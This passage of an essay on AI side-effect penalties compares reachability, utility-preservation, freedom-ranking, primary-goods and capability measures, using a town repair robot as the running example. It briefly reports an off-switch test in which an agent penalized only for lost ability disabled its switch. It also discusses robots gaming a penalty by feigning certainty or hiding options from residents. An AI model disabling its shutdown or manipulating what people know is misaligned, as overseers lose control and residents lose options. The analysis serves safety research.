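The mixture of riders in the last section is a structured distribution of this kind, and with equal stakes for everyone it favoured keeping the station open. Choosing such a distribution requires judging which goals people have, how common they are and how bad it is to fail at each. Sampling from the distribution can also miss rare goals. In the 2020 experiments, the agent estimated its reward from ten sampled tasks at a time. If 2% of possible residents rely on the green bus, a single sample of ten would contain none of them about 82% of the time. The samples average out over a long training run, but that doesn't help if a robot samples only once before blocking the bus.

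### Charging for losses or for any change

Relative reachability penalizes an action only when it makes something harder to reach, while attainable utility preservation penalizes any change, including improvements. The second rule is strange as a measure of freedom, because almost every freedom ranking in the previous sections treats a new option as a gain, or at worst as worth nothing. Suppose the robot could open a tram line on its way to the repair, so that the list has five states, four of them reachable. If relative reachability penalized any change, the penalty for opening the tram would be 1/5, the same as for closing the station. With random rewards, the penalty would be 0.03 for the tram and 0.05 for the station.

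Turner and colleagues worried that penalizing only losses of ability would not stop a robot from disabling its off switch. If its designers are about to switch it off, a robot that does nothing will be unable to collect any rewards. Disabling the switch lets it collect all of them, which counts as a gain in ability and so isn't penalized. In their off-switch test, the version penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while the version penalized for any change left it alone, provided that it looked far enough ahead. (A version that compared its abilities only one step ahead failed, because the shutdown lay further in the future.) Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in their own version of the test when they used the do-nothing baseline. They also noted that penalizing any change makes it harder for an agent to improve anything.

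Designers have not settled on one measure. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages only the negative changes across several value functions, because the penalty is meant to punish harm.

The argument for penalizing gains is about the robot's power, and the argument for penalizing only losses is about the resident's options, so both have merit. All three penalties measure what the *agent* can reach or collect and treat the resident only as part of the environment. This made no difference in the town, because the robot and the resident lost the same states. But suppose the robot has a key and can reopen the station at any time. With γ = 1, relative reachability then gives no penalty for closing the station, although the resident has no key and no train. A designer who measured the two separately could penalize any increase in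 the robot's power and any decrease in the resident's options, and let the robot open the tram line without penalty. That would require a model of what the resident can do, which none of the three penalties includes.

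## Is freedom valuable in itself or only for what it brings?

Suppose the repair robot does have a good model of the resident, which includes the facts that any bus suits her, that she never takes the train, and that neither is likely to change. Whichever repair it does, she will take a bus to work tomorrow, as she would have if the robot had never come. But she now has two or three options, depending on the repair, instead of four. Has the robot taken anything from her that a penalty should count?

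That depends on why her options mattered. Freedom has only *instrumental value* if options are worth having just for what they lead to, such as a better journey, and on that view this resident has lost almost nothing. It has *intrinsic value* if having options is worth something even when they never improve what she ends up with, and on that view she lost something of value in both repairs. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) illustrates the difference with a person who is going to buy insurance. If freedom of choice has intrinsic value, she should be better off when she may skip the insurance than when she must buy it, even though she ends up with the same policy.

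### Why options might matter

Options have instrumental value both for satisfying a person's present preferences (indirect utility) and for satisfying those she may have later (flexibility).

Barberà and colleagues give three further reasons to value freedom, which don't depend on how well anyone's preferences are satisfied. Two come from the nineteenth-century liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill. He thought it good for a society that its members live in different ways, and letting people choose is an effective way to achieve that. He also thought that choosing develops a person's faculties, though this holds only for choices that take some thought, unlike picking a good apple over a rotten one. The third reason comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people give meaning to their lives by shaping them according to an overall plan, which they cannot do if others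 make their choices.

Sen holds that choosing can itself be part of living well. Gustafsson recounts Sen's example of two people who are equally starved. One has no food, and the other could eat but refuses for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second person is better off overall because she could have eaten.

Writers disagree about which of these reasons are intrinsic. Barberà and colleagues count only Nozick's argument as intrinsic. They classify both of Mill's as instrumental, because those arguments treat freedom as a means to social diversity or to better judgement. Ferreira et al. group the development of judgement with Nozick's and Sen's arguments, as reasons to value freedom beyond its instrumental benefits. They seem to use "instrumental" more narrowly, to mean "useful for getting a better option". In the broader sense, even Nozick's argument may be instrumental, because choosing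 might be only a means to a meaningful life. His defenders can reply that a life someone has shaped for herself consists partly of her choices, so choosing is part of that good life rather than a means to it.

Sen's example raises a similar difficulty, which he noticed himself. If we say that the religious person is fasting while the other is merely starving, and that fasting is the better option, indirect utility could explain why the religious person is better off without appealing to the value of choice. Gustafsson answers that this only moves the information about what she could have chosen into the description of the option. If a robot locked her kitchen, she would eat the same as before, but she would no longer be fasting.

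Carter's position is harder to classify. He argues in *A Measure of Freedom* that freedom has value that does not depend on which options are open. Gustafsson cites him among the defenders of intrinsic value, but this kind of value can also be instrumental. Money is useful only for what it buys, but we want it before we know what we will buy. Similarly, people who can't predict which options they will need have a reason to want options in general. That argument should appeal to AI designers, who can't predict which options other people will need.

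### A paradox about the tram

Gustafsson himself thinks that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. He argues that if it had any, that value would have to meet five conditions, which are jointly impossible:

- If a rational person could prefer either of two options to the other, having both offers better freedom of choice than having one.
- Extra options add nothing if every rational person must prefer something already in the set to all of them.
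- Extra options never make freedom of choice worse.
- No single option offers better freedom of choice than any other single option.
- The relation "at least as good freedom of choice as" is transitive.

The town example can show the conflict. Suppose rational people may disagree about whether the bus or the train is better, but must all prefer a new tram to both. The bus and the train then add nothing to the tram, so the tram alone is at least as good as all three together. All three are at least as good as the bus and the train, because extra options do no harm. The bus and the train together are better than the bus alone. The tram alone therefore offers better freedom of choice than the bus alone, although a person with only one of them has no choice.

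The result resembles Jones and Sugden's theorem, but Gustafsson's conditions are weaker in some crucial respects, so they are harder to reject as too demanding. A believer in intrinsic value can still resist the result. Someone who follows Mill can argue that extra options sometimes do harm, citing Sugden's case of the obviously better option. Someone who follows Carter can argue that inferior options do add something. Gustafsson replies to this second argument that an inferior option adds to the amount of freedom but not to its value.

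His argument is strongest against the general, unexplained claim that choice is good in itself. When a defender gives a reason, it usually conflicts with one of the five conditions, and we then have to decide whether the reason is more convincing than the condition.

### Rankings that try to respect both

A person can value freedom both in itself and for what it brings, so economists have looked for rankings that reflect both. Sen suggested starting with a freedom ranking and supplementing it with the person's preferences. Gravel (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, asked when the combined ranking is transitive.

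To see the difficulty, use set inclusion wherever it can rank two sets, and indirect utility everywhere else. For a resident who likes all buses equally:

{red, green} ≻ {red}, by set inclusion

{red} ~ {blue}, by indirect utility

{blue} ~ {red, green}, by indirect utility

The two ties imply that {red, green} ties with {red}, which contradicts the first line. Gravel proved that the combined ranking is transitive only if the person already prefers one set to another whenever the first offers more freedom, in which case the freedom ranking is redundant. Gravel also showed that the combined ranking is always quasi-transitive, which means that its strict comparisons are transitive and only the ties can cause inconsistencies. The designer of a penalty still cannot assign numbers that match the ranking in this example, because {blue} would have to equal both {red} and {red, green} while {red,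 green} stayed above {red}.

The example needs a freedom ranking that leaves some pairs of sets unranked, so that preferences can rank them. The counting rule ranks every pair. Ferreira et al. describe two transitive ways of combining it with indirect utility, both proposed by Bossert and colleagues in 1994. The first ranks sets by their best option and counts options only to break ties, while the second counts options first and uses the best option to break ties. Neither allows a trade-off, since the slightest improvement in the best option outweighs a hundred extra options under the first, and one extra option outweighs any improvement in quality under the second.

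In 2025, Fayard and colleagues proposed a compromise that does allow trade-offs. They designed it for capability sets, which contain the lives a person is really able to lead, but it works for any options with scores on several dimensions, such as speed and comfort. Let v(a) be the value that the person herself gives to a combination of scores a. The rule is

Φ(S) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, over every combination a that some option in S equals or beats

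The rule uses the same region as the volume measure, but it adds up value over that region instead of measuring only its size. The function φ sets how much more a highly valued combination counts than a poor one. If φ is constant, the rule reduces to volume.

Fayard and colleagues compare the rule with two extremes. At the instrumental extreme, a set is worth as much as its best option. At the intrinsic extreme, a person is free to reach a level of well-being only if she can reach *every* combination worth that much, so a set is worth the lowest level of well-being at which some combination is out of her reach. In their example, each of two scores runs from 0 to 10 and the person values their sum.

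| Rule | One option: (10, 3) | Two options: (2, 10), (5, 5) | Eight options, from (1, 8) to (8, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental extreme | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Compromise, φ = v² | 1,540 | 1,476 | 1,302 |
| Compromise, φ = v | 195 | 210 | 204 |
| Compromise, φ = √v | 74.0 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Intrinsic extreme | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each set ranks first under the compromise for some choice of φ. Fayard and colleagues do not determine which φ a person has, leaving that to later work. The rule also needs v, the person's own valuation of every possible combination, which the repair robot lacks. And it can miss a real gain, a fault that Fayard and colleagues found in volume.

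Even at the intrinsic extreme, a person gets credit only for options that no other option in the set beats. Fayard and colleagues intend this result and agree with Sen about hopping.

### What people say about hospital menus

Many people disagree with them about useless options, at least when the options are hospitals. In March 2021, Ferreira et al. surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about two otherwise identical men who need a low-risk operation followed by four days in hospital. The men's insurance plans offer different menus of hospitals, with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. For each of 15 pairs of menus, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered.

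Under the survey's definition, a participant showed that she valued freedom in itself if she said that one menu offered more freedom than the other, that its best hospital was no better, and that it was still the better plan. On average, participants judged the freer menu's best hospital to be no better in about 7 of the 15 comparisons, and they called the freer menu the better plan in 48% of those cases. Of the participants who faced at least one such case, 85% called the freer menu the better plan at least once. Among those who at least once judged the freer menu's best hospital to be worse, about a third still favoured such a menu.

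Ferreira et al. then matched each participant's answers to the closest of 23 rules from the literature, allowing for random errors. In judging freedom, 68% of participants fitted rules that put the size of the menu first, including 38% who fitted plain counting. Only 3% fitted rules based on the preferences a reasonable person might have, which much of the theory favours. In judging which plan was better, the largest group, 37%, fitted rules that look at the best option, while the share fitting size-based rules fell to 16%. No single rule fitted more than 14% on this question, and the fit was looser than for freedom. The pattern for freedom held in every country, though the share using size-based rules ranged from 57% in China and Japan to 81% in Portugal.

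One comparison added a bad hospital, rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort, to a menu of two good ones. 55% of participants said that this increased freedom, but only a quarter said that it made the plan better, and 28% said that it made the plan worse. Two other comparisons are relevant to the three buses example. When the extra hospital was nearly a copy of the ones already on the menu, 52% thought the longer menu was the better plan, and when it was clearly different, 60% did. Participants gave some weight to diversity, but much less than the theorists who object to counting buses do.

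The desire for flexibility can't explain all of this. Participants' answers still revealed intrinsic value in 40% of relevant cases where flexibility could not favour the larger menu, for example because the extra options were plainly inferior. A stronger worry is that the question about the better plan always came last, right after participants had thought about freedom. Ferreira et al. wanted people to weigh freedom against quality, and acknowledge that the order may have made both more salient. Varying whether freedom or quality came first made little difference, but every version included freedom. Participants were also judging for strangers, gave up nothing themselves, and saw no menu with more than three hospitals, so the results don't show what people would give up for a fortieth bus line.

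People choosing for themselves, however, can value a menu less than its best item. Subjects did so in a laboratory experiment on consumption that Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, two of the survey's five authors, published in 2020. Ferreira et al. suggest that the subjects feared making a mistake with a longer menu. The same fear may explain why some survey participants thought the dreadful hospital made a plan worse. In the working-paper version of the survey, Ferreira et al. add that people who pick their own menus lose no freedom overall, since narrowing the menu is their own choice.

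If that is right, the two findings are compatible, because someone may be glad to shorten her own menu and still object when somebody else does it. Any options the repair robot removes are another person's, so the survey comes closer to its situation, although it compared menus that people already had and did not ask how they felt about losing an option.

### When the robot knows what she wants

A designer who accepts both kinds of value could add them together:

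penalty = [U(baseline) − U(actual)] + ι · [F(baseline) − F(actual)]

Here U is Arrow's expected indirect utility, F is a measure of freedom that the designer thinks valuable in itself, and ι sets how heavily F counts. Suppose the robot assigns probability p to the resident being a train rider, and ignore breakdowns for now. Closing the station lowers U by p, while blocking two buses doesn't lower it. As the robot gets to know her and p falls towards zero, the instrumental difference between the two repairs disappears, and they can differ only in F.

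If F is the number of options, the penalties are p + ι for closing the station and 2ι for blocking the buses, so the robot closes the station once p is less than ι. If F is the sum of weighted attributes, with the values used earlier, the penalties are p + 4ι and 2ι, so the robot keeps the station open however much it learns. The choice of freedom measure therefore makes the most difference when the resident's goals are known.

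Different reasons for valuing options suggest different versions of F, and some don't suggest any. The table applies each reason to the resident who is happy with any bus.

| Why options matter | Cost of closing the station | Cost of blocking two buses | Does the cost fade as the robot learns her tastes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying present preferences | None | None | Yes, completely |
| Flexibility | Small, unless her tastes change | Two spare lines | Partly |
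| Exercising judgement (Mill) | None, if the choice was obvious to her | None | Yes, for obvious choices |
| Diversity in society (Mill) | The town's only train | Small | No |
| Shaping one's own life (Nozick) | Small, unless her plans depend on it | Small, unless her plans depend on them | Partly |
| Choosing as part of living well (Sen) | She no longer chooses the bus over the train | Small | No |
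| Options as such (Carter) | One option | Two options | No |

Flexibility gives a surprising answer if each line again breaks down on one day in ten. Someone who is certain to want a bus needs the spare buses and has no use for the train, so the robot should close the station. For it to do better by keeping the station open, there has to be a chance of about one in ten that she will turn into a train rider. (Closing the station costs 0.9 times that chance, and blocking the buses costs 0.099 times the chance that she won't.)

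The instrumental part of the penalty can reasonably shrink as the robot learns, because much of it guards against not knowing what people want. But a robot whose penalty shrinks as it becomes surer of people's tastes gains from being overconfident, and gains more from making people easier to predict. Such a robot would see Bob, who stopped wanting to be a doctor after the ban on medical education, as a man with settled preferences. A designer can reduce the problem by basing p only on evidence that the robot cannot influence, and by never letting p reach zero.

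The intrinsic part, if there is one, should not fade. The survey gives some reason to set ι above zero, but less reason to use counting for F. People counted options when asked about freedom but mostly looked at quality when asked which plan was better, and a side-effect penalty is supposed to track what is bad for people. Keeping ι small also matters in practice, because every repair removes something, and a robot that heavily penalizes the loss of each useless option will do no repairs.

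The remaining options are those the resident doesn't use and those she hasn't noticed. Never having used the train is weak evidence that it is worthless to her, and every reason in the table except satisfying present preferences can justify giving it some protection. Unnoticed options are harder to deal with. *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices* (Arlegi and Dimitrov, 2005) ranks sets in which a person knows some options well and others too poorly to judge. One of its rules counts only the known options. Another subtracts the number of unknown options from the number of known ones, because a supermarket shelf full of unfamiliar brands can be a nuisance.

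Suppose the resident knows the red bus, the blue bus and the train but doesn't know where the green bus goes. If only known options count, she scores 3, and the robot can block the green bus without penalty. If each unknown option subtracts a point, she scores 2, and blocking the green bus raises her score to 3. Under either rule, telling her the green bus's route would raise her score to 4, but a penalty that applies only to losses gives the robot no reason to tell her. Worse, a robot that can keep people from hearing about an option can then remove it without penalty.

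Sen's reason for valuing choice gives us little reason to protect options a person hasn't noticed, because someone who starves beside a full larder she has never heard of is not fasting. Unnoticed options matter because she might find out about them. A penalty can account for this by estimating how likely she would have been to discover the green bus if the robot had neither blocked it nor kept quiet about it.

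## Can a list of all-purpose resources stand in for unknown goals?

All the measures so far start from a set of options, and much of their trouble comes from deciding what goes into it. In his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls instead started by asking which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who in it they would be or what they would want from life. He called this imagined situation the *original position*. People in it can't judge principles by how well they would serve their own goals. Rawls thought they would look instead at how much they could expect to have of certain things that help with almost any goal, which he called *primary goods*.

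The repair robot has about as little information about the resident's goals as she would have in the original position. But it may well be able to predict that a repair will cause her to lose money or her job.

### Two arguments for one list

Rawls's first argument was that a rational person wants rights, liberties, opportunities, powers, income and wealth "whatever else he wants" (quoted in Wolff 2022, *The Indexing Problem*), because these goods will advance any plan of life.

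In terms of reference preferences, the claim is that every plan of life a rational person might have ranks more of any primary good above less of it. If so, a person with at least as much of every primary good as her neighbour, and more of one, is better placed under all the plans. This is Foster's unanimity ranking, applied to what people hold instead of what they can choose. The measurer doesn't need to survey people's goals, because the ranking is the same for every plan.

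Put this way, the argument sounds like a factual claim, with apparent exceptions. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty does not want more wealth. Rawls pointed out in the book that nobody has to accept more than she wants, so a larger share does not harm the monk. But the argument promised that the goods would help him, which is a stronger claim.

Rawls later gave a different argument. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), he admitted that *A Theory of Justice* had been ambiguous about whether the list rested on social theory alone or on a particular conception of the person, and he now chose the latter. He wrote that a survey of people's common ends could not settle what belongs on the list, because people may share few ends or none, and the ends they do share may not serve the purposes of a theory of justice.

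Rawls started from citizens who are free and equal and who cooperate with one another over a whole life. These citizens have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to honour fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good (roughly, an idea of what makes a life worth living). The goods on his list are the ones citizens need to develop and use these powers, and to advance whatever ends they have at the time.

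| Primary good | Why a free and equal citizen needs it |
|---|---|
| Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, conscience and association, the integrity of the person, and political rights | To form and revise a conception of the good, and to develop a sense of justice |
| Freedom of movement and choice of occupation, with diverse opportunities to choose from | To pursue her ends, and to act on a change of mind |
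| Powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility | To give scope to her capacities for self-government and social life |
| Income and wealth | To achieve a wide range of ends, since money can be exchanged for other things |
| The social bases of self-respect | To have a lively sense of her own worth and pursue her ends with confidence |

The goods are nearly the same as before, but a measurer who wants to be neutral between goals gets something different from the second argument. Rawls brought out the difference with two functions. Let x be what a person has, and let y be everything about her that affects how satisfied she will be with it, including her goals. A utilitarian who wants to compare people's overall satisfaction needs a function of both:

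w = u(x, y)

Rawls's index of primary goods is

g = f(x, p)

where p describes the features that free and equal citizens share, and is the same for everyone. Arrow's measure of freedom copes with unknown goals by averaging over them. Rawls's index leaves them out, and puts a standard citizen in the place of the actual person.

The index is therefore only as neutral as p. A woman who thinks the best life is one of unquestioning obedience to a religious authority sees no value in being able to revise her conception of the good, so she has little reason to accept a list that gives that ability a large place. On the first argument, the goods would serve her plan too, but the second argument doesn't imply this.

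The change also affects what would count as evidence against the list. Finding many people with no use for some good is a reason to remove it if the list rests on what people need for their plans, but not if it rests on an ideal of citizenship, where the dispute is a moral one. The citizenship basis has an advantage in Bob's case. Although he no longer wants to be a doctor, the ban on medical education still takes away some of his free choice of occupation, so the index falls whatever he now feels about it.

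### Does wealth help everyone equally?

Adina Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), and Thomas Nagel, in a review of Rawls's book the same year, objected that the list is not neutral because goods such as wealth serve some plans better than others. Nagel was thinking partly of people who believe a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society, which no individual share of income can buy.

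The objection still applies even if everyone wants more of every good. Suppose that doubling a glider pilot's income raises her chance of living as she wants from 20% to 80%, while doubling a monk's raises his from 95% to 96%. Both are better off, but the pilot gains far more. An index that counts income the same way for both treats the two gains as equal. That may be acceptable in a theory of justice, but a side-effect penalty depends on the sizes of the losses.

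Rawls did not claim that primary goods serve all plans equally well. In the 1982 essay he wrote that it is neither possible nor desirable to let everyone advance their ends whatever these are, since some people may want to oppress others. He thought it was enough for everyone to have a sufficiently wide range of worthwhile lives open to them. His index of primary goods isn't meant to measure how satisfied people are or how far they succeed. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, he rejected the charge that his theory is arbitrarily biased towards individualism, and connected the theory with five ideas of the good, including primary goods.

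This is a good answer to someone who thinks justice requires every way of life to flourish equally, but it doesn't help someone who wanted a neutral measure of how much people have lost. Rawls imagined a society in which one group values contemplating nature and another values competition and adventure. Both groups need income and freedom of association. But if the income comes from building ski lifts in a quiet valley, the index can rise for everyone while the first group loses most of what it cared about.

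Expensive tastes raise a related problem. In his review of the book, *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), Arrow compares a man who is satisfied with water and soy flour to another who is desperate without rare clarets and plovers' eggs. If they have the same income, Rawls's index counts them as equally well off.

Rawls accepted this. He replied that people have some part in forming their tastes, and that those with modest tastes have presumably adjusted their likes to the income they could expect. He thought it would be unfair to give them less in order to spare others the results of their own lack of foresight. He described this as a division of responsibility, in which society guarantees the liberties, the opportunities and a fair share of the other goods, and citizens fit their ends to the share they can foresee.

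This reply doesn't work for the repair robot. A resident who took a job on the far side of town because there was a train did what Rawls asks of citizens by planning around what she could expect to have. If the robot closes the station, it upsets a plan that was reasonable when she made it. Telling her to adjust her ends would make her bear the burden of the robot's side effect.

### The index problem

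So far we have only compared people when one of them has at least as much of everything. Often one person has more of one good and less of another. Suppose we score wealth and powers of office in units. One person has 4 of wealth and 1 of powers, written (4, 1), and another has (2, 2). With equal weights, the first person is better off:

4 + 1 = 5, against 2 + 2 = 4

If powers have a weight of 3 and wealth a weight of 1, the second is better off:

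4 + 3 = 7, against 2 + 6 = 8

The second person is better off whenever a unit of powers is worth more than two units of wealth. The *index problem* is that, even with both people's holdings fixed, the choice of weights decides which of them is worse off, and so which of them a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should help.

Rawls introduced primary goods to avoid comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Arrow argued that as long as there is more than one good, weighting them raises the same difficulty in principle. He also argued that if we were willing to reduce everything to a single good, utilitarians could do so too, and add up people's shares of it.

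Lengthening the list makes matters worse. Arrow's 1973 example was a haemophiliac who needed about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If health isn't on the list, he counts as equal to a healthy person with the same income. If we add health, we have to decide how much health is worth how much money, and people's preferences on that differ.

An obvious way out is to ask people for their own weights. Say that Ann gives wealth and powers a weight of 1 each, while Ben gives wealth 1 and powers 3. We want a consistent ranking of how well off they are that meets two conditions. It should agree with each person's own weights when it compares two situations for that same person. And anyone who has more of every good than somebody else should rank higher, whoever they are. Now compare four situations:

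- Ann with (4, 1) is better off than Ann with (2.1, 2.1), because by her weights the scores are 5 and 4.2.
- Ann with (2.1, 2.1) is better off than Ben with (2, 2), because she has more of both goods.
- Ben with (2, 2) is better off than Ben with (4.1, 1.1), because by his weights the scores are 8 and 7.4.
- Ben with (4.1, 1.1) is better off than Ann with (4, 1), because he has more of both goods.

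These comparisons form a circle, so no ranking meets both conditions. We can keep people's own weights and accept that someone with more of everything will sometimes count as worse off than someone with less, or we can use one set of weights for everyone and overrule those who disagree with it.

Rawls wanted a single index for comparing everyone's situation, but he said little about how to build it. Wolff, in *The Indexing Problem Part One* (2013), complains that he glossed over the difficulty by admitting that we must "rely on our intuitive capacities". Economists took the difficulty more seriously. Plott presented his contribution in *Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1978) as an impossibility result, and Douglas Blair returned to the question of how to index primary goods in 1988.

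In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), Allan Gibbard argued that Rawls had given no adequate directions for constructing an index of primary goods. He proposed a version of the theory that replaces the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. A partial ordering avoids arbitrary weights by leaving some pairs unranked, as set inclusion does. Rawls reports that Gibbard also examined the case where income is the only good that counts, and showed that the theory can then conflict with the Pareto principle, under which a change that everyone prefers is an improvement. For example, if everybody would gladly give up a tenth of their pay for a shorter working week, the change is still a loss for all of them when measured by income alone.

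Rawls at least narrowed the index problem. In his just society, everyone has the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and no gain in income can justify taking these away. Nobody has to weigh liberty against money, so the index only has to cover powers, income and wealth, and the bases of self-respect. Rawls also needs the index only to find the worst-off group and judge how well it is doing. Groups at the bottom of a society tend to have less of everything, and when they do, they rank last whatever the weights.

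How much this helps depends on whether people with more of one good also have more of the others. When they don't, as with (4, 1) and (2, 2), the ranking still depends on the weights. In 1982 Rawls used his theory in its "simplest form", counting only income and wealth, and conceded that this form presumably couldn't settle the choice between a property-owning democracy and democratic socialism, because that choice depends on the weights.

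The repair robot cannot use this shortcut, because each of its repairs takes away something different. Arrow noted that Rawls's theory has an advantage over utilitarianism, because finding the worst-off person only requires ranking people. The robot's designer does not benefit from this advantage either.

### Goods, or what goods do for people

Sen (1980), in *Equality of What?*, made the more basic objection that even a perfect index of primary goods would measure the wrong thing. He saw advantage as a relationship between persons and goods, and called it a kind of "fetishism" to treat the goods themselves as advantage. Rawls counts income rather than what income does for people, and the social bases of self-respect rather than self-respect itself. This matters because people differ a good deal in what they can do with the same goods. Sen proposed looking instead at basic capabilities, such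 as being able to move about or to take part in the life of the community.

Sen called weighting capabilities to form an index a serious difficulty, comparable to the one Rawls faces with primary goods, and expected the weights to depend partly on each society's conventions. So the index problem doesn't favour either primary goods or capabilities.

Rawls made some concessions. His 1982 essay sets special medical needs aside by assuming that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range. For needs outside that range, he thought Sen's idea might be an essential complement to his own. He also wrote that his theory might have to give up primary goods if nobody could find a way for it to allow for ordinary illness.

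The philosopher Thomas Pogge defended resource measures more firmly in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002). He argued that many complaints against them apply only to crude versions that count only income. A better version can also count clean air, safety from crime and access to public services, and can look at what each family member receives instead of the family's total. Pogge admits that Rawls's own version can go wrong. It ranks someone whose best option is a job in Alaska at $910 a month above someone whose best option is the same job in San Diego at $900, although the first person will spend far more than the extra $10 on heating and warm clothes. But a resource measure can correct this by counting location as part of the package.

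Pogge is also unconvinced by Sen's point that resources are only means. He argues that being well nourished and able to move about are mostly means too, so the same argument would count against capabilities. In his view, the remaining disagreement is over whether society should compensate for natural differences in what people can do with their resources. He imagines two young workers who do identical work for the same wage. He says we may agree that money matters only for what it buys and still find it unfair to tax one of them less because he gets less out of his money.

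Pogge mainly demands that each side produce a *public criterion* of justice, a standard by which a society can openly assess its institutions. He thinks that neither Sen nor Martha Nussbaum, the other main advocate of capabilities, has shown that their approach can supply one to rival Rawls's. Rawls had stressed that primary goods can be publicly checked. Whether a state guarantees freedom of conscience depends on its laws and on how officials enforce them, which the public can observe without examining citizens' states of mind. Income and wealth are harder to measure, but once we agree on a measure, anyone can in principle check how two people compare.

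Pogge also thinks that resource measures can treat disabled people with more respect. As he describes it, a capability theorist gives a blind person extra resources because she is less able to use them. A defender of resource measures can say instead that society treats her worse by designing its traffic signals for sighted people, and owes her a guide dog to make up for it. If the signals were audible as well as visible, justice might not require the dog.

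Pogge's example may prove less than he wants. *Is Pogge a Capability Theorist in Disguise?* argues that he relies on the idea of capabilities without acknowledging it. It is hard to say what is wrong with a silent traffic signal without saying that a blind person can't use it to cross the road. Pogge also concedes that people in the original position, as Rawls describes them, would choose a criterion that takes natural abilities into account, because they care about succeeding in their ends and their success will depend partly on those abilities. If he is right, Rawls's own argument counts against measuring resources alone.

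### Penalising lost resources

A designer could build a side-effect penalty from such a list in the same form as the penalties that AI researchers have already proposed:

penalty = the sum over goods k of wₖ · max(rₖ(s′) − rₖ(s), 0)

Here rₖ(s) is how much of good k the resident has in the actual state, rₖ(s′) is how much she would have had in the baseline, and wₖ is the weight of that good.

This penalty has several advantages. It requires perhaps a dozen quantities, such as the resident's money, possessions, working hours and legal rights, while relative reachability requires a list of every state the world could be in. Many of these quantities appear in records that an auditor could inspect. The penalty measures what the resident has, so a robot wouldn't lower it by having its own key to the station. Splitting her savings between two accounts doesn't change their total, so the individuation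 problem mostly disappears for money. And because her attitudes don't enter the formula, a robot can't reduce the penalty by persuading her that she never needed what it took.

The formula counts losses separately for each good, much as relative reachability counts them for each state, so a robot can't make up for destroying her right to vote by paying her. Rawls ruled out such exchanges by putting liberty first. But a designer can't give liberty absolute priority, because if closing a street for an hour counted as a loss of free movement, no street repair would be worth doing. Rawls presumably wouldn't count the closure, since his list covers liberties that a society's laws and institutions assign, and roadworks don't change those.

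Neither closing the station nor blocking two buses changes the resident's income, her possessions or her legal freedom to travel. If the fares are the same, both repairs get a penalty of zero, even though simply counting her options would show that she had lost some. The penalty therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer one repair to the other.

Following Pogge, the designer could add access to public transport to the list. But then someone has to decide how much access a station provides compared with two bus lines, which raises the earlier questions about similar options again. Market prices can't be used to settle these questions in general. The source file that was emptied in the test of language-model agents probably had no resale value, and neither do most people's family photographs.

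The defence of resource measures may not extend this far. Rawls intended primary goods for judging the main institutions of a society, and said that whether they suit other cases is a separate question. Pogge draws a similar line in answering a parable of Sen's, in which a woman named Annapurna can hire only one of three poor labourers. One is the poorest, one is the unhappiest, and one could use the wages to cure a disease. Even if Annapurna should hire the third, Pogge says, we can't infer that a tax system should track capabilities too, because different principles may apply to personal choices and to institutions.

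The same distinction limits what the robot's designer can take from his defence. A robot choosing between two repairs in one town is more like Annapurna than a tax system, and it may be able to find out things about the residents that no tax office could. A rule that governs every repair robot in a country is closer to an institution, so the case for using a few quantities that anyone can check is much stronger. Such a rule would still respond late to some kinds of damage. If a robot closed the station and all three bus lines, a penalty on lost income would be zero until the resident lost her job.

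## What do capabilities capture that options and resources miss?

Now suppose the resident uses a wheelchair. Every bus in town has steps at the door, and only the train is step-free. If the robot closes the station, she can no longer get to work, although she has the same income, possessions and legal rights as before and three bus lines still pass her house. If it blocks two bus lines instead, she loses nothing she could use. A penalty on lost resources is zero for both repairs, and a penalty on the number of lines lost would lead the robot to close the station.

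A defender of counting can correctly reply that a bus she can't board was never one of her options, so for her set A is empty and set B contains one option. But the robot's map shows the bus lines and not who can board them. The robot needs an account of how a bus line or a sum of money becomes something a particular person can do, and Sen's work on capabilities supplies one.

### From goods to lives

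A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as being well fed, getting to work or taking part in the life of the community. A *capability* is a person's real ability to achieve a functioning if she chooses to. Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, sets out the notation that Sen introduced in 1985:

- x is the list of goods the person has.
- c(x) gives the characteristics of those goods. Bread has calories, and a bus has seats, a route and steps at the door. These are the same for everyone.
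- f is one way in which this person could use those characteristics, and F contains all the ways open to her.
- b is the resulting list of functionings, so b = f(c(x)).

She usually has some choice of goods too, because she can spend her money differently. If X contains every bundle of goods she could get, her *capability set* is

Q = all the lists f(c(x)), for any f in F and any x in X

Each member of Q describes a whole way of living, which matters when achieving one functioning rules out another. Suppose that someone on a low wage can afford either a week's fares or a week of decent meals, but not both. If we write each option as (travels, eats well), with 1 for success and 0 for failure, her set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1). A list of her separate abilities would include both travelling and eating well, without showing that she has to choose between them.

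If we consider only one functioning for now, getting to work, a neighbour who can climb steps has two possible lives, one at work and one at home, both before the repair and after either version of it. The wheelchair user has the same two lives before the repair and after version B, but after version A she can only stay at home, so the robot should keep the station open.

Three ways of getting to work still produce only one functioning, so this calculation ignores duplicates without anyone having to judge how alike two buses are. Whether a mapmaker lists the bus lines separately no longer matters. Instead, the designer has to decide which functionings to list. If the list includes travelling without harassment, the women-only green bus offers something that the red bus doesn't. Otherwise, the robot can block the green bus without penalty.

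### Conversion factors

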